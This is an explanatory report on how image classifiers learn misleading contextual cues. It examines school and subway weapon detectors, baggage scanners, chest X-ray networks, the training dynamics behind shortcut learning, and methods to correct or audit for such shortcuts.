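*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Bhowmik et al., 2019) tested Faster R-CNN on real images of guns, gun parts and knives. The detector scored 88 after training on real images and 78 after training on composites. The gap could arise because the detector relied on traces of pasting, or because the composites were less varied or less realistic than real scans. Pasting harmless objects into bags in the same way would help to separate these explanations, since a detector that relied on the traces would flag those objects too.

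### Europe's test standard

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, has a common test method for automated prohibited item detection systems. Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe it as the first international equipment standard for this kind of detection. It certifies how well X-ray scanner systems detect threats automatically.

Certifying a scanner system is more useful to an airport than a score on a public benchmark, because the test images come from the system itself. But the EDS results suggest that a detector certified on one scanner would need to be retested before use on another scanner model. It might also need to be retested when the scanner's parts have worn.

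### Whether any study isolates a cue

None of these studies isolates a contextual cue. Isaac-Medina and colleagues came close when they checked whether an item's position in the image, one possible cue, affected the detectors' errors. They found no clear pattern for position, though missed items were consistently smaller than average. However, they tested each detector on the collection it was trained on, where any link between position and label would still have held.

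In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such cues during training. They had no record of which scanner made each image, so they grouped images with similar backgrounds and penalized the detector for relying on features whose link with the label changed between groups. On held-out images from SIXray, the metro collection they trained on, this penalty alone raised mAP from 87.7 to 92.0. This is weak evidence of a misleading cue, because removing a cue that helps on SIXray should normally lower the score there. The gain may just reflect better training.

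They also report an mAP of 81.7 on another collection, HiXray, without training on it. That score is hard to interpret because a detector that had learned only SIXray's labels could not assign any of HiXray's. According to Cani and colleagues, SIXray's labels cover guns, knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors, while HiXray's cover items such as laptops, phones, water bottles and lighters.

A background-only control like Shaya's, with the prohibited items covered, would be more direct. Scanning the same packed bags on two machines would then isolate the effect of the scanner, because differences in what people had packed could not explain why a detector did worse on the second machine's images.

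## Weapon detectors in schools and subway stations

Schools and transit systems use automated weapon detectors on the public, and two of these detectors, Evolv Express and Omnilert, have a public record of mistakes. The record comes from regulators, police, investigators and lawsuits, not from controlled tests like those on baggage scanners. It includes many false alarms but little evidence that could link an alarm to a cue learned somewhere else.

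### Evolv Express in schools

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner for stadiums, hospitals and schools. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. It is not an image classifier, but a new environment can still cause problems because students bring different things to school than fans bring to a stadium.

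In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged that scanners in schools had flagged laptops, binders and water bottles while missing some weapons. In October 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it warned that the scanners would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

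These errors can occur without a misleading cue. A laptop or the metal rings of a binder may resemble a weapon to the sensor, and lowering the alarm threshold flags more weapons but also more of these harmless objects. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes similar errors in a trial of a different kind of detector, Wi-AI, which looks for weapons by analyzing how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. It confused binders, metal water bottles and battery packs with weapons. The head of the company that makes it blamed "environmental challenges", a vague phrase that could refer to many features of the building or the students' belongings.

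Evolv's settlement with the FTC bars it from misrepresenting what its scanners can do and lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. In a response published in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company said the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products. That answer seems too generous. The charges did concern advertising, but according to Ferguson's summary, the complaint also alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on either account.

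The FTC also objected to Evolv's use of a supposedly independent test by a center for sports security. It alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the center to remove negative findings from its report. That makes the report a poor baseline for how the scanner performs at stadiums.

According to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026), police charged a Texas student after an Evolv scanner detected a firearm at the school. One detection doesn't show how many weapons the scanners miss.

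### The New York subway trial

New York City tried the same company's scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that police performed 2,749 scans in 30 days. The scanners raised 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%, and found 12 knives and no guns. Police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or tools that riders may carry.

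It is tempting to compare the 4% in the subway with the 50% at the school and conclude that the scanner does much worse in schools. But the school's rate followed an increase in sensitivity, and police did not publish the setting they used. Riders and students also carry different things. Both factors appear in a simple formula for the false alarm rate among people without weapons:

false alarm rate = Σ over groups i of pᵢ(venue) × aᵢ(setting),

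where pᵢ is the share of people in group i, defined by what they carry, and aᵢ is the chance that someone in that group sets off an alarm.

Suppose that, at one setting, the scanner flags 40% of people with a laptop and 2% of everyone else. If 90% of students carry a laptop, the school's false alarm rate is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 36%. If 10% of subway riders carry one, the station's rate is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6%. The scanner flags people with laptops at the same rate in both places, so the gap comes entirely from how many people carry them. If the school chose a lower setting that flagged 10% of people with laptops and 1% of others, its rate would fall to 9%.

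The two percentages may not measure the same thing. The subway figure is the share of scans that produced a false alarm. The FTC's announcement does not define its 50%, which could be a share of scans or of alarms. If each knife in the subway set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms, and 91% of them were false. The subway trial therefore did worse than the school if the 50% is also a share of alarms.

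The trial also can't show how many weapons the scanners missed. The published figures cover only what the scanners flagged, so riders may have carried no guns, or the scanners may have missed some. Police also did not say how many riders refused a search, and people carrying weapons had reason to refuse.

### The Kenwood High School alert

Omnilert is closer to the image classifiers in the earlier cases. Its software searches video from ordinary security cameras for visible guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the company's staff review alerts before passing them to a school, whose officials decide whether to involve the police. Baltimore County, Maryland, began using the system in 2023 and now has it in all its public schools.

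On October 20, 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old student who was eating chips outside Kenwood High School after football practice. In a later lawsuit, summarized in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the students said that eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the student and three friends, and found no weapons.

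Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that the bag itself had not triggered the alert, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. The inspector general attributed the alert to the movement of the student's hand, including its position and angle, as it was near the hip or pocket and held something that extended slightly beyond the fingers. A company spokesperson instead said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun.

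Of the two explanations, only the hand's position involves a contextual cue, because a hand is not part of a gun. Pictures of armed people usually show a hand closed around something, and a detector trained on them could learn to treat that grip as a sign of a gun. The cue would be misleading at a school, where students hold phones, bottles and snacks in much the same way. If the lighting was responsible, which is plausible because the alert came after sunset, the problem was a poor image of the object, like the dark and blurred pictures from wildlife cameras.

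Both may have contributed. According to Matthews, the inspector general also listed the object's reflective properties among the causes, which overlaps with the company's explanation. But neither explanation is backed by an experiment that changed the hand or the lighting and ran the software again. An explanation of a single alert is an informed guess without this kind of test, which DeGrave and colleagues performed by swapping side markers between X-rays.

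Other reported failures also have ordinary explanations. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* describes a detector that mistook a clarinet, which is long and dark like a rifle barrel, for a gun. In Nashville, a student injured in a January 2025 school shooting has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system missed the gunman's weapon and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has ruled on those allegations. If they are true, the camera may not have captured enough of the gun for any detector to recognize it.

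### The software's error and the human one

The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that reviewers recognized the Kenwood alert as false within about two minutes, so the alert alone did not bring police to the school.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
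| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the message. Fifteen people had received the alert, although under the district's procedure the safety office made the decision and other staff received the alert only for their information. The inspector general recommended that staff use the company's app instead of text messages, and that the district review how many people receive alerts and train staff and police twice a year.

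A more accurate detector would have prevented the incident, but so would a clearer cancellation notice. The company's reviewers also used their own judgment in forwarding the alert. The incident therefore cannot be attributed to image recognition alone, and the armed response does not show whether the software relied on a misleading cue.

### What the alert counts show

The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false. The inspector general reported that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. If both of the inspector general's figures cover the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required a call.

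Matthews points out that alerts that needed no police response were not necessarily mistakes, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alerts where guns are rare. Suppose a district's cameras record 10 million objects, ten of them guns. A detector that found all ten and wrongly flagged one harmless object in 10,000 would raise about 1,000 false alerts, so about 99% of its alerts would be false. The low share of alerts that needed police is a serious practical problem, but it isn't evidence of shortcut learning.

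The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. This error is possible even if the scores are accurate, since one in ten images with that score should contain no gun. To check the scores, the company would have to measure what share of all images scored near 90% contained a gun.

The student, who is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found no evidence of it. According to The Banner, this was partly because the software considers objects and not a person's race or gender. That is weak reassurance, because the chest X-ray networks made more errors for some groups of patients even though they weren't given any patient's group. Comparing false alert rates between groups of students, at the same cameras and in similar light,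 would be a better test.

### Official reviews in 2026

Maryland is running a two-year study of weapon detection in its middle and high schools. The interim report, the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), is based on a survey of all 24 school systems. Four used software that searches camera video, and six more were considering it. The center warns that detection depends heavily on how a detector is configured, that finding small knives depends on the sensitivity setting, and that a person must check every alert.

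The center set a deadline of December 1, 2026, for its final report and planned to include formal evaluations of the technologies' efficacy and bias. But state law keeps information about individual schools confidential, and the center omits it from everything it publishes, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to use the study to compare the same detector's alert rates between schools.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reports that Evolv's bag scanner now holds a designation under the SAFETY Act, as its walk-through scanner already did. This federal law limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. The designation gives Evolv legal protection but doesn't provide a published comparison of error rates by venue.

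The Kenwood lawsuit could change how schools handle alerts. The students filed it on November 17, 2026, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing them. They want the court to bar the county from using the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. These procedures would not reveal why the software flagged the student.

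### Tests that could identify a cue

Testers could carry the same packed bags through Evolv Express scanners at a school, a stadium and a subway station, all at the same sensitivity. If the alarm rates matched, differences in everyday alarm rates at that sensitivity would probably come from what people carry. If they didn't match, something about the venue would be affecting the scanner, though it could be nearby metal or electrical interference rather than a learned cue. Operators could also publish their everyday alarm rates at a fixed sensitivity, along with the number of people scanned and the item that set off each alarm. Outsiders could then estimate each part of the formula above instead of comparing two unexplained percentages.

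A staged trial of Omnilert's detector could separate the effect of hand position from that of lighting. An actor would stand in front of one camera with a replica gun, a bag of chips or nothing, holding the hand either angled at the hip or open in front. Each pose would be filmed in daylight and after dark, for twelve combinations. Alerts on an empty hand at the hip would suggest that the hand's position is the cue. If the bag caused alerts only after dark, in either hand position, that would support the company's explanation. If the true alert rates were 5% without the cue and 20% with it, about 75 clips with the cue and 75 without it would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

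Even a clear result would show only that the software responds to the hand. To show that it carried the cue over from its training data, the company would also have to check how often that hand position appeared with a gun and with harmless objects in the training images.

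## Where the cues come from and why training keeps them

The seven cases involve different cues, and the evidence that classifiers rely on them varies widely in strength. The last column of the table shows only the strength of that evidence, not how much accuracy drops.

| Case | Cue | How it became tied to the label | What changed | Evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital markers, image style, chest drains | Hospitals had different disease rates or supplied different classes; doctors had already treated many patients | Hospital, or stage of treatment | Strong: altering disease rates changed the scores, and swapping markers changed predictions |
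| Tissue slides | Stain and scanner signature | Mutations and outcomes differed between hospitals | Laboratory | Strong in controlled experiments, moderate for particular traits |
| Household objects | Rooms and surroundings | Most training photographs came from a few rich countries | Country and income | Weak: the objects changed too |
| Satellite images | Urban appearance | Urban places were richer on average | Task: ranking places within cities or within the countryside | Moderate for wealth maps, weak for land use |
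| Military vehicles | The ground around the vehicle | Each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground | Terrain | Strong for radar benchmarks, weak for systems in the field |
| Baggage scanners | None identified | Unknown | Scanner, bags and items | Very weak |
| Weapon detectors | Possibly the position of a hand | Pictures of guns often show a hand holding one | Venue | Weak: one alert and no experiment |

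The evidence is strongest where researchers could change the cue without changing the object. Nobody has done this for household photographs, packed bags or school camera alerts.

### How a cue gets into the data

A detail of the setting becomes a useful cue when it varies with the label. This often happens when developers pool images from sites where the target class occurs at different rates, as pneumonia did at NIH and Mount Sinai. In the extreme case, developers collect each class from a separate source, as in the early COVID-19 datasets.

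In the radar benchmarks, the cue came from how the images were staged, with each vehicle on its own patch of ground. A chest drain is different because it appears in the image as a result of treating the disease.

Cues can also arise by chance. Ye and colleagues list sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlations, and it matters most in small datasets. Suppose a dataset has eight patients, and each of 1,000 irrelevant details has a 50% chance of appearing in each patient's images. The chance that a detail matches all eight labels is 1 in 256, so about four details would predict the disease perfectly in these patients. Adding thousands of image tiles from the same eight patients would not remove these coincidences.

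### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the expectation that adding data from the hospital where a model will be used improves the model there. Using chest X-ray collections from NIH, Boston, Stanford and Spain, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital, then tested both networks at both hospitals. They repeated this for nine labels and every pairing of hospitals, which gave 108 comparisons. In each, they measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the worst of the four results.

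Adding training images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included that hospital's patients. When the researchers kept the total number of training images the same, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so the benefit of having more images had offset some of the harm.

Differences in disease rates can explain this, as in the pneumonia study. For example, 26% of the Stanford images showed edema, compared with 1.2% of the Spanish ones. A network that uses the hospital as a cue will tend to miss edema in Spanish patients and to predict it in Stanford patients who don't have it.

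Compton and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 47 comparisons where accuracy fell. In 37 of them, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the others. Another possible explanation is that adding a hospital with little disease made the networks less likely to diagnose disease in any patient, which would lower accuracy for sick patients at both hospitals and raise it for healthy ones. Each of these two groups combines sick patients from one hospital with healthy patients from the other, so the result is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

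The harm also depended on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often hurt them on pneumonia, even though the rates of both conditions varied between hospitals. Pneumonia was harder to recognize, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%, compared with 36% for an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that the hospital cue is more useful to a network when the disease is hard to see.

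The hospital was again easy to recognize. A network given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each X-ray identified which of the four collections the image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### The first step of training

In the earlier example with features that were 85% and 95% reliable, the cue was the better guide, so a learner had good reason to follow it. Training can also favor a cue over a core feature that is never wrong. Suppose that:

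- the label y is +1 or −1;
- the core feature equals y in every image;
- the cue equals 3y in 95% of images and −3y in the other 5%.

The classifier's score is w₁ × core + w₂ × cue, and it predicts +1 when the score is positive. Both weights start at zero. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average of e^(−y × score), a loss that is large when the score has the wrong sign. Each step changes a weight by the step size times the average of

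y × feature × e^(−y × score).

At the start every score is zero, so the last factor is 1 for every image. The average is then 1 for the core feature and 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 for the cue. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 1 and 2.7. An image with the label +1 and a cue that disagrees has a score of 1 − (2.7 × 3) = −7.1, so the classifier mislabels it. A smaller step would bring the score closer to zero but not change its sign.

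Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the general rule. If the cue has size B and agrees with the label with probability p, the first step changes its weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. A large cue can therefore determine the prediction even when it is unreliable. If the cue above agreed with the label only 70% of the time, its weight would be 1.2, and an image whose cue disagreed with its label would still have a negative score, 1 − 3.6 = −2.6.

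The best classifier for these images ignores the cue. Any weight on the cue moves the agreeing images away from the decision boundary but brings the disagreeing ones closer, which reduces the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training image. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, approaches this solution very slowly. The table gives the results of solving the equations for steps of 0.01. A feature's contribution is its weight times its size, and a positive score in the last column means a correct answer.

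| Steps | Core feature's contribution | Cue's contribution | Score when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| about 760 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0 |
| about 4,100 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| about 570 million | 14.7 | 1.47 | 13.2 |

The cue's contribution levels off at ½ ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47, where the combined gradient from the few disagreeing images balances that from the many agreeing ones. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. In this example, the classifier therefore gets all the disagreeing images wrong until about step 760, after which it classifies every image correctly. Even after 4,100 steps, it would fail in an environment where the cue pointed to the wrong class and was more than twice its usual size.

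### Gradient starvation

The core feature's weight grows slowly because images that the classifier already gets right have little effect on it. At each step, an image's influence is proportional to e^(−y × score), so once its score reaches 5 on the correct side, it has less than 1% of the influence it had at the start. If the cue alone produces such scores for most images, those images add almost nothing to the core feature's weight, even though they all show the feature.

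*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define it more precisely by saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network when two features differ in strength and learning one affects how the network learns the other. They give the example of a network learning from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, it makes no errors that would lead it to learn chess.

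Pezeshki and colleagues tested the explanation by penalizing large scores, a method they call spectral decoupling. The penalty discourages the network from becoming very confident from one feature, so it keeps learning the others. They trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digit's color matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. On the test images, a network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7%, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. A network trained on gray digits scored 73.0%, close to the 75% maximum set by errors in the labels.

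The corrected network had still learned the color. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but with much less confidence. It did better on the full images because it had also learned the shapes. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the method's settings using images from the test environment.

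### Memorizing the exceptions

No single number in a real photograph equals the label. Animals of one species differ in pose, size and markings, so a classifier has to combine many measurements. Nagarajan and colleagues found, for both handwritten digits and small photographs, that the more images a classifier had to separate this way, the larger its weights had to be. Finding the largest margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that separate the images by a fixed amount, so using the cue can increase the margin if it lets the classifier separate the images with smaller weights.

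A classifier can use the cue for the majority of images and fit only the exceptions with other features. Because there are few exceptions, this takes smaller weights than separating all the images by the core feature. For a cue of size 1, Nagarajan and colleagues show that the cue's weight is at least about

1 − 2√r,

where r is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If r is 1/16, the cue's weight is at least about 0.5. If r is 1/100, it is at least about 0.8, nearly enough for the cue to classify the majority by itself.

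Longer training does not help here, because the solution with the largest margin also uses the cue. A large network can memorize the exceptions, the few training images whose cue disagrees with their label, by fitting details peculiar to them. It then makes no errors on the training images, so further training does little to change it, but it may still misclassify new images whose cue and label disagree.

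To separate this effect from the slow training in the toy example, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the cue matched the label in half of the images. They copied the matching images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copying does not change which weights separate the images, but networks trained on the larger set still relied more on the cue. How often a cue matches the label therefore matters even when the exceptions are no harder to fit.

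### Simple and conspicuous cues

Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, which is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. They placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Either half was enough to recognize the class, and a network trained on the photographs alone was 95.4% accurate. Four standard image networks trained on the combined images relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones had no effect on their predictions, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

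In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and each of the complex ones predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and were about 95% accurate. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

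These datasets exaggerate the contrast between features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have mostly demonstrated simplicity bias on partly artificial images, where features are easier to define. A hospital's scanner marks may well be a simpler feature than signs of pneumonia, but nobody can count the straight pieces in the decision boundary that each one requires.

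In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use a broader idea, availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature. They trained a network on images containing a circle and a square, where each shape's color helped predict the label. When the circle was much larger, the network relied too heavily on the circle's color, even when the square's color predicted the label better. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use it.

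The researchers found similar results with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, so an ideal classifier would have made little use of the background. But as they strengthened the link between background and label, the network's accuracy fell sharply on birds with the wrong background. Covering parts of the background, enlarging the bird, and removing the background's color each reduced the errors.

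Hermann and colleagues also found that linear classifiers were relatively free of this bias. This is compatible with the toy example, where a linear classifier favors the larger cue at first but training gradually corrects this, because Hermann and colleagues compared models with the ideal classifier after training. In their experiments, the bias was stronger in nonlinear networks and grew with the number of layers.

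A cue's availability is hard to measure separately from how well the cue predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that one measure of availability rose as the cue's correlation with the label increased. When an image had several cues, the measure could also miss one that the network learned later.

### Equal scores, different models

If the cue in the toy example agreed with the label in every training image, a classifier that used only the core feature and one that used only the cue would both score 100% in the training environment. In an environment where the cue was reversed, the first would still score 100% and the second would score 0%. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of several equally accurate models a developer gets.

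Which cues a classifier learns can depend on training details that have little to do with the task, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. According to Ye and colleagues, a large learning rate tends to favor simple patterns that many images share, while a small one makes it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorize.

### Correcting the training

Corrections help test these explanations, because a method that targets one cause should work where that cause is present. The simplest correction is rebalancing, which makes the cue agree with the label only half of the time. In the toy example, the first step would then give the cue a weight of 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.

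Compton and colleagues rebalanced their data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. Adding a second hospital's data had lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 comparisons, and rebalancing raised it in 45 of them. This supports their view that the difference in disease rates caused much of the drop. But the rebalanced network beat one trained at a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had not lowered accuracy, rebalancing lowered it in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

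Rebalancing requires knowing the cue's value in each image, which here is the hospital. It also cannot make two groups equally easy to learn. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can do worse on one group because that group's images are more complex, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

Group-weighted training, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced as Group DRO, keeps all the images but gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. Pezeshki and colleagues compared it with their own method on telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, so a network could use a person's gender as a cue for hair color.

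| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| Group-weighted | 91.8% | 87.8% |

The training images therefore contained enough information to recognize most blond men, but ordinary training had failed to use it. Group-weighted training requires labels for gender as well as hair color. Spectral decoupling does not require gender labels, but it assumes that one feature dominates the others, and the researchers had to tune four settings for this task. Group weighting can also fail when the groups do not correspond to the cue, which may be why it did not help on the satellite benchmark, where each year was a group.

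Another correction retrains only the last layer of a network, which combines the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2022 that this can be enough to make a network robust to spurious cues. If it works, the earlier layers must already have represented the core feature, and the fault lay in how much weight the last layer gave it. Researchers got a similar result with the household photographs when they retrained the last layer on Dollar Street images.

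This can be compatible with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the complex features completely. They measured what affected a network's predictions, and a feature can be present in the earlier layers without affecting those. Pretraining on other images may also supply core features that a network would not learn from the biased data alone. Retraining the last layer requires some images in which the cue does not predict the label, and it cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned.

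Feature disentanglement tries to separate the cue from the core feature inside the network. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. Each divides the network's features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the cue, and penalizes any statistical dependence between them:

loss = classification error + λ × dependence,

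where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The versions differ in how they measure dependence. The researchers also tested adversarial training, which keeps a single set of features and penalizes the network when a second classifier can identify the cue from them.

In one test, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading cue was the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, patients of one sex had fluid and patients of the other did not. The table gives the results on test images where sex and diagnosis were unrelated and on images where the link was reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the features the network used to detect fluid. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

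| Training method | AUC, no link | AUC, link reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement in AUC. It left more information about sex in the features than the best disentanglement methods did, but the network made little harmful use of it. Disentanglement helped more on eye scans where the cue was an artificial noise pattern. When the link between the noise and the label was reversed, the AUC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for rebalancing with distance correlation.

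The benefits were generally small when the link between cue and label was moderate. On handwritten digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until the link exceeded 85%. The mutual information method took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

All these methods require someone to identify the cue and label it in the training images. Müller and Berens tested only one known cue at a time, and they warn that a network may start relying on another when training suppresses the first. If a hospital corrected its network for patients' sex, the network could still rely on side markers.

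## Finding a misleading cue before deployment

Some audits for misleading cues need only the labeled images. Others need a trained model and a suspected cue, or enough computing power to train the model many times. Cues that nobody suspects are the hardest to find.

### Naming the source of an image

An auditor can start by training a network to predict the source of each image, such as the hospital or the scanner. If the network does much better than chance on new images, the images contain information about their source that a classifier could use.

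Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three large collections of web images that are supposed to be diverse. After training on a million images from each, their network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A small network with about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, and twenty human experts averaged 45.4%.

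As a control, Liu and He randomly divided a single collection into several pretend datasets. A network could only memorize which dataset each image belonged to, so it learned nothing that applied to new images. If a network did succeed on new images, the test would be faulty, perhaps because the same patients appeared in the training and test sets.

Researchers disagree about which cues reveal the collection an image came from. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) made several versions of the images from the same three collections, each keeping only one kind of information, and trained a new network on each version.

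| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Average color | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

They concluded that the collections differ substantially in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, for example, and DataComp has many digital graphics.

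Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute most of the accuracy to image size instead. Developers resize images to a standard size before training, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks classified 75–83% of them as DataComp images. When they shrank every image further and then enlarged it, accuracy fell from about 85% to 70%, although this also removed real detail. They also grouped the images by content without using the source labels, and the groups matched the sources only 47% of the time.

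The 47% figure probably understates the differences in content. Grouping separates images by their largest differences, such as animals versus buildings, and these need not be the differences between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same features with source labels reached 67%. The source could also be identified 64% of the time from captions, which contain no traces of resizing. Both content and image size seem to contribute.

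A classifier can use traces of image size or differences in content as cues, so an auditor should consider both. Processing all images in the same way can reduce traces of size, but correcting a difference in content requires new images or a different selection.

A recognizable source is harmful only if it also predicts the label. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department were easy to tell apart, but knowing the department barely helped predict pneumonia. The next step is therefore to tabulate the source against the label and calculate how well the source alone predicts the label, as with the hospital-only AUC for pneumonia. The table should include every recorded detail, not just the hospital. *ShortKit-ML*, which describes a toolkit of tests for shortcuts in medical images, cites a case in which the scanner model strongly predicted hip fractures.

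A table cannot reveal a cue that nobody recorded, such as a chest drain. Another test is to predict the task label from a part of the image that doesn't show the object. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a version that uses a small, apparently blank patch of background from each image. If the patch predicts the label, the dataset contains a cue. As with the background-only tests on radar images, a model trained on whole images may not rely on that cue.

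### Removing, adding or editing a suspected cue

An auditor who suspects that a trained model relies on a cue can make pairs of images that differ only in that cue and compare the model's outputs. If the outputs change consistently across many pairs, the model responds to the cue. The auditor also needs a control edit, because almost any alteration can change a network's output. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, swapped random patches as a comparison for swapping the side markers on X-rays.

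Their results also show why an auditor should edit in both directions. Swapping the markers greatly changed the network's estimate for the negative X-ray but barely changed it for the positive one. An auditor who had edited only the positive X-ray and counted changed diagnoses would have found none. Removing a cue can also have little effect when another cue carries the same information. For example, if both the marker and the image border identify the hospital, a model can still use the border after the marker is removed.

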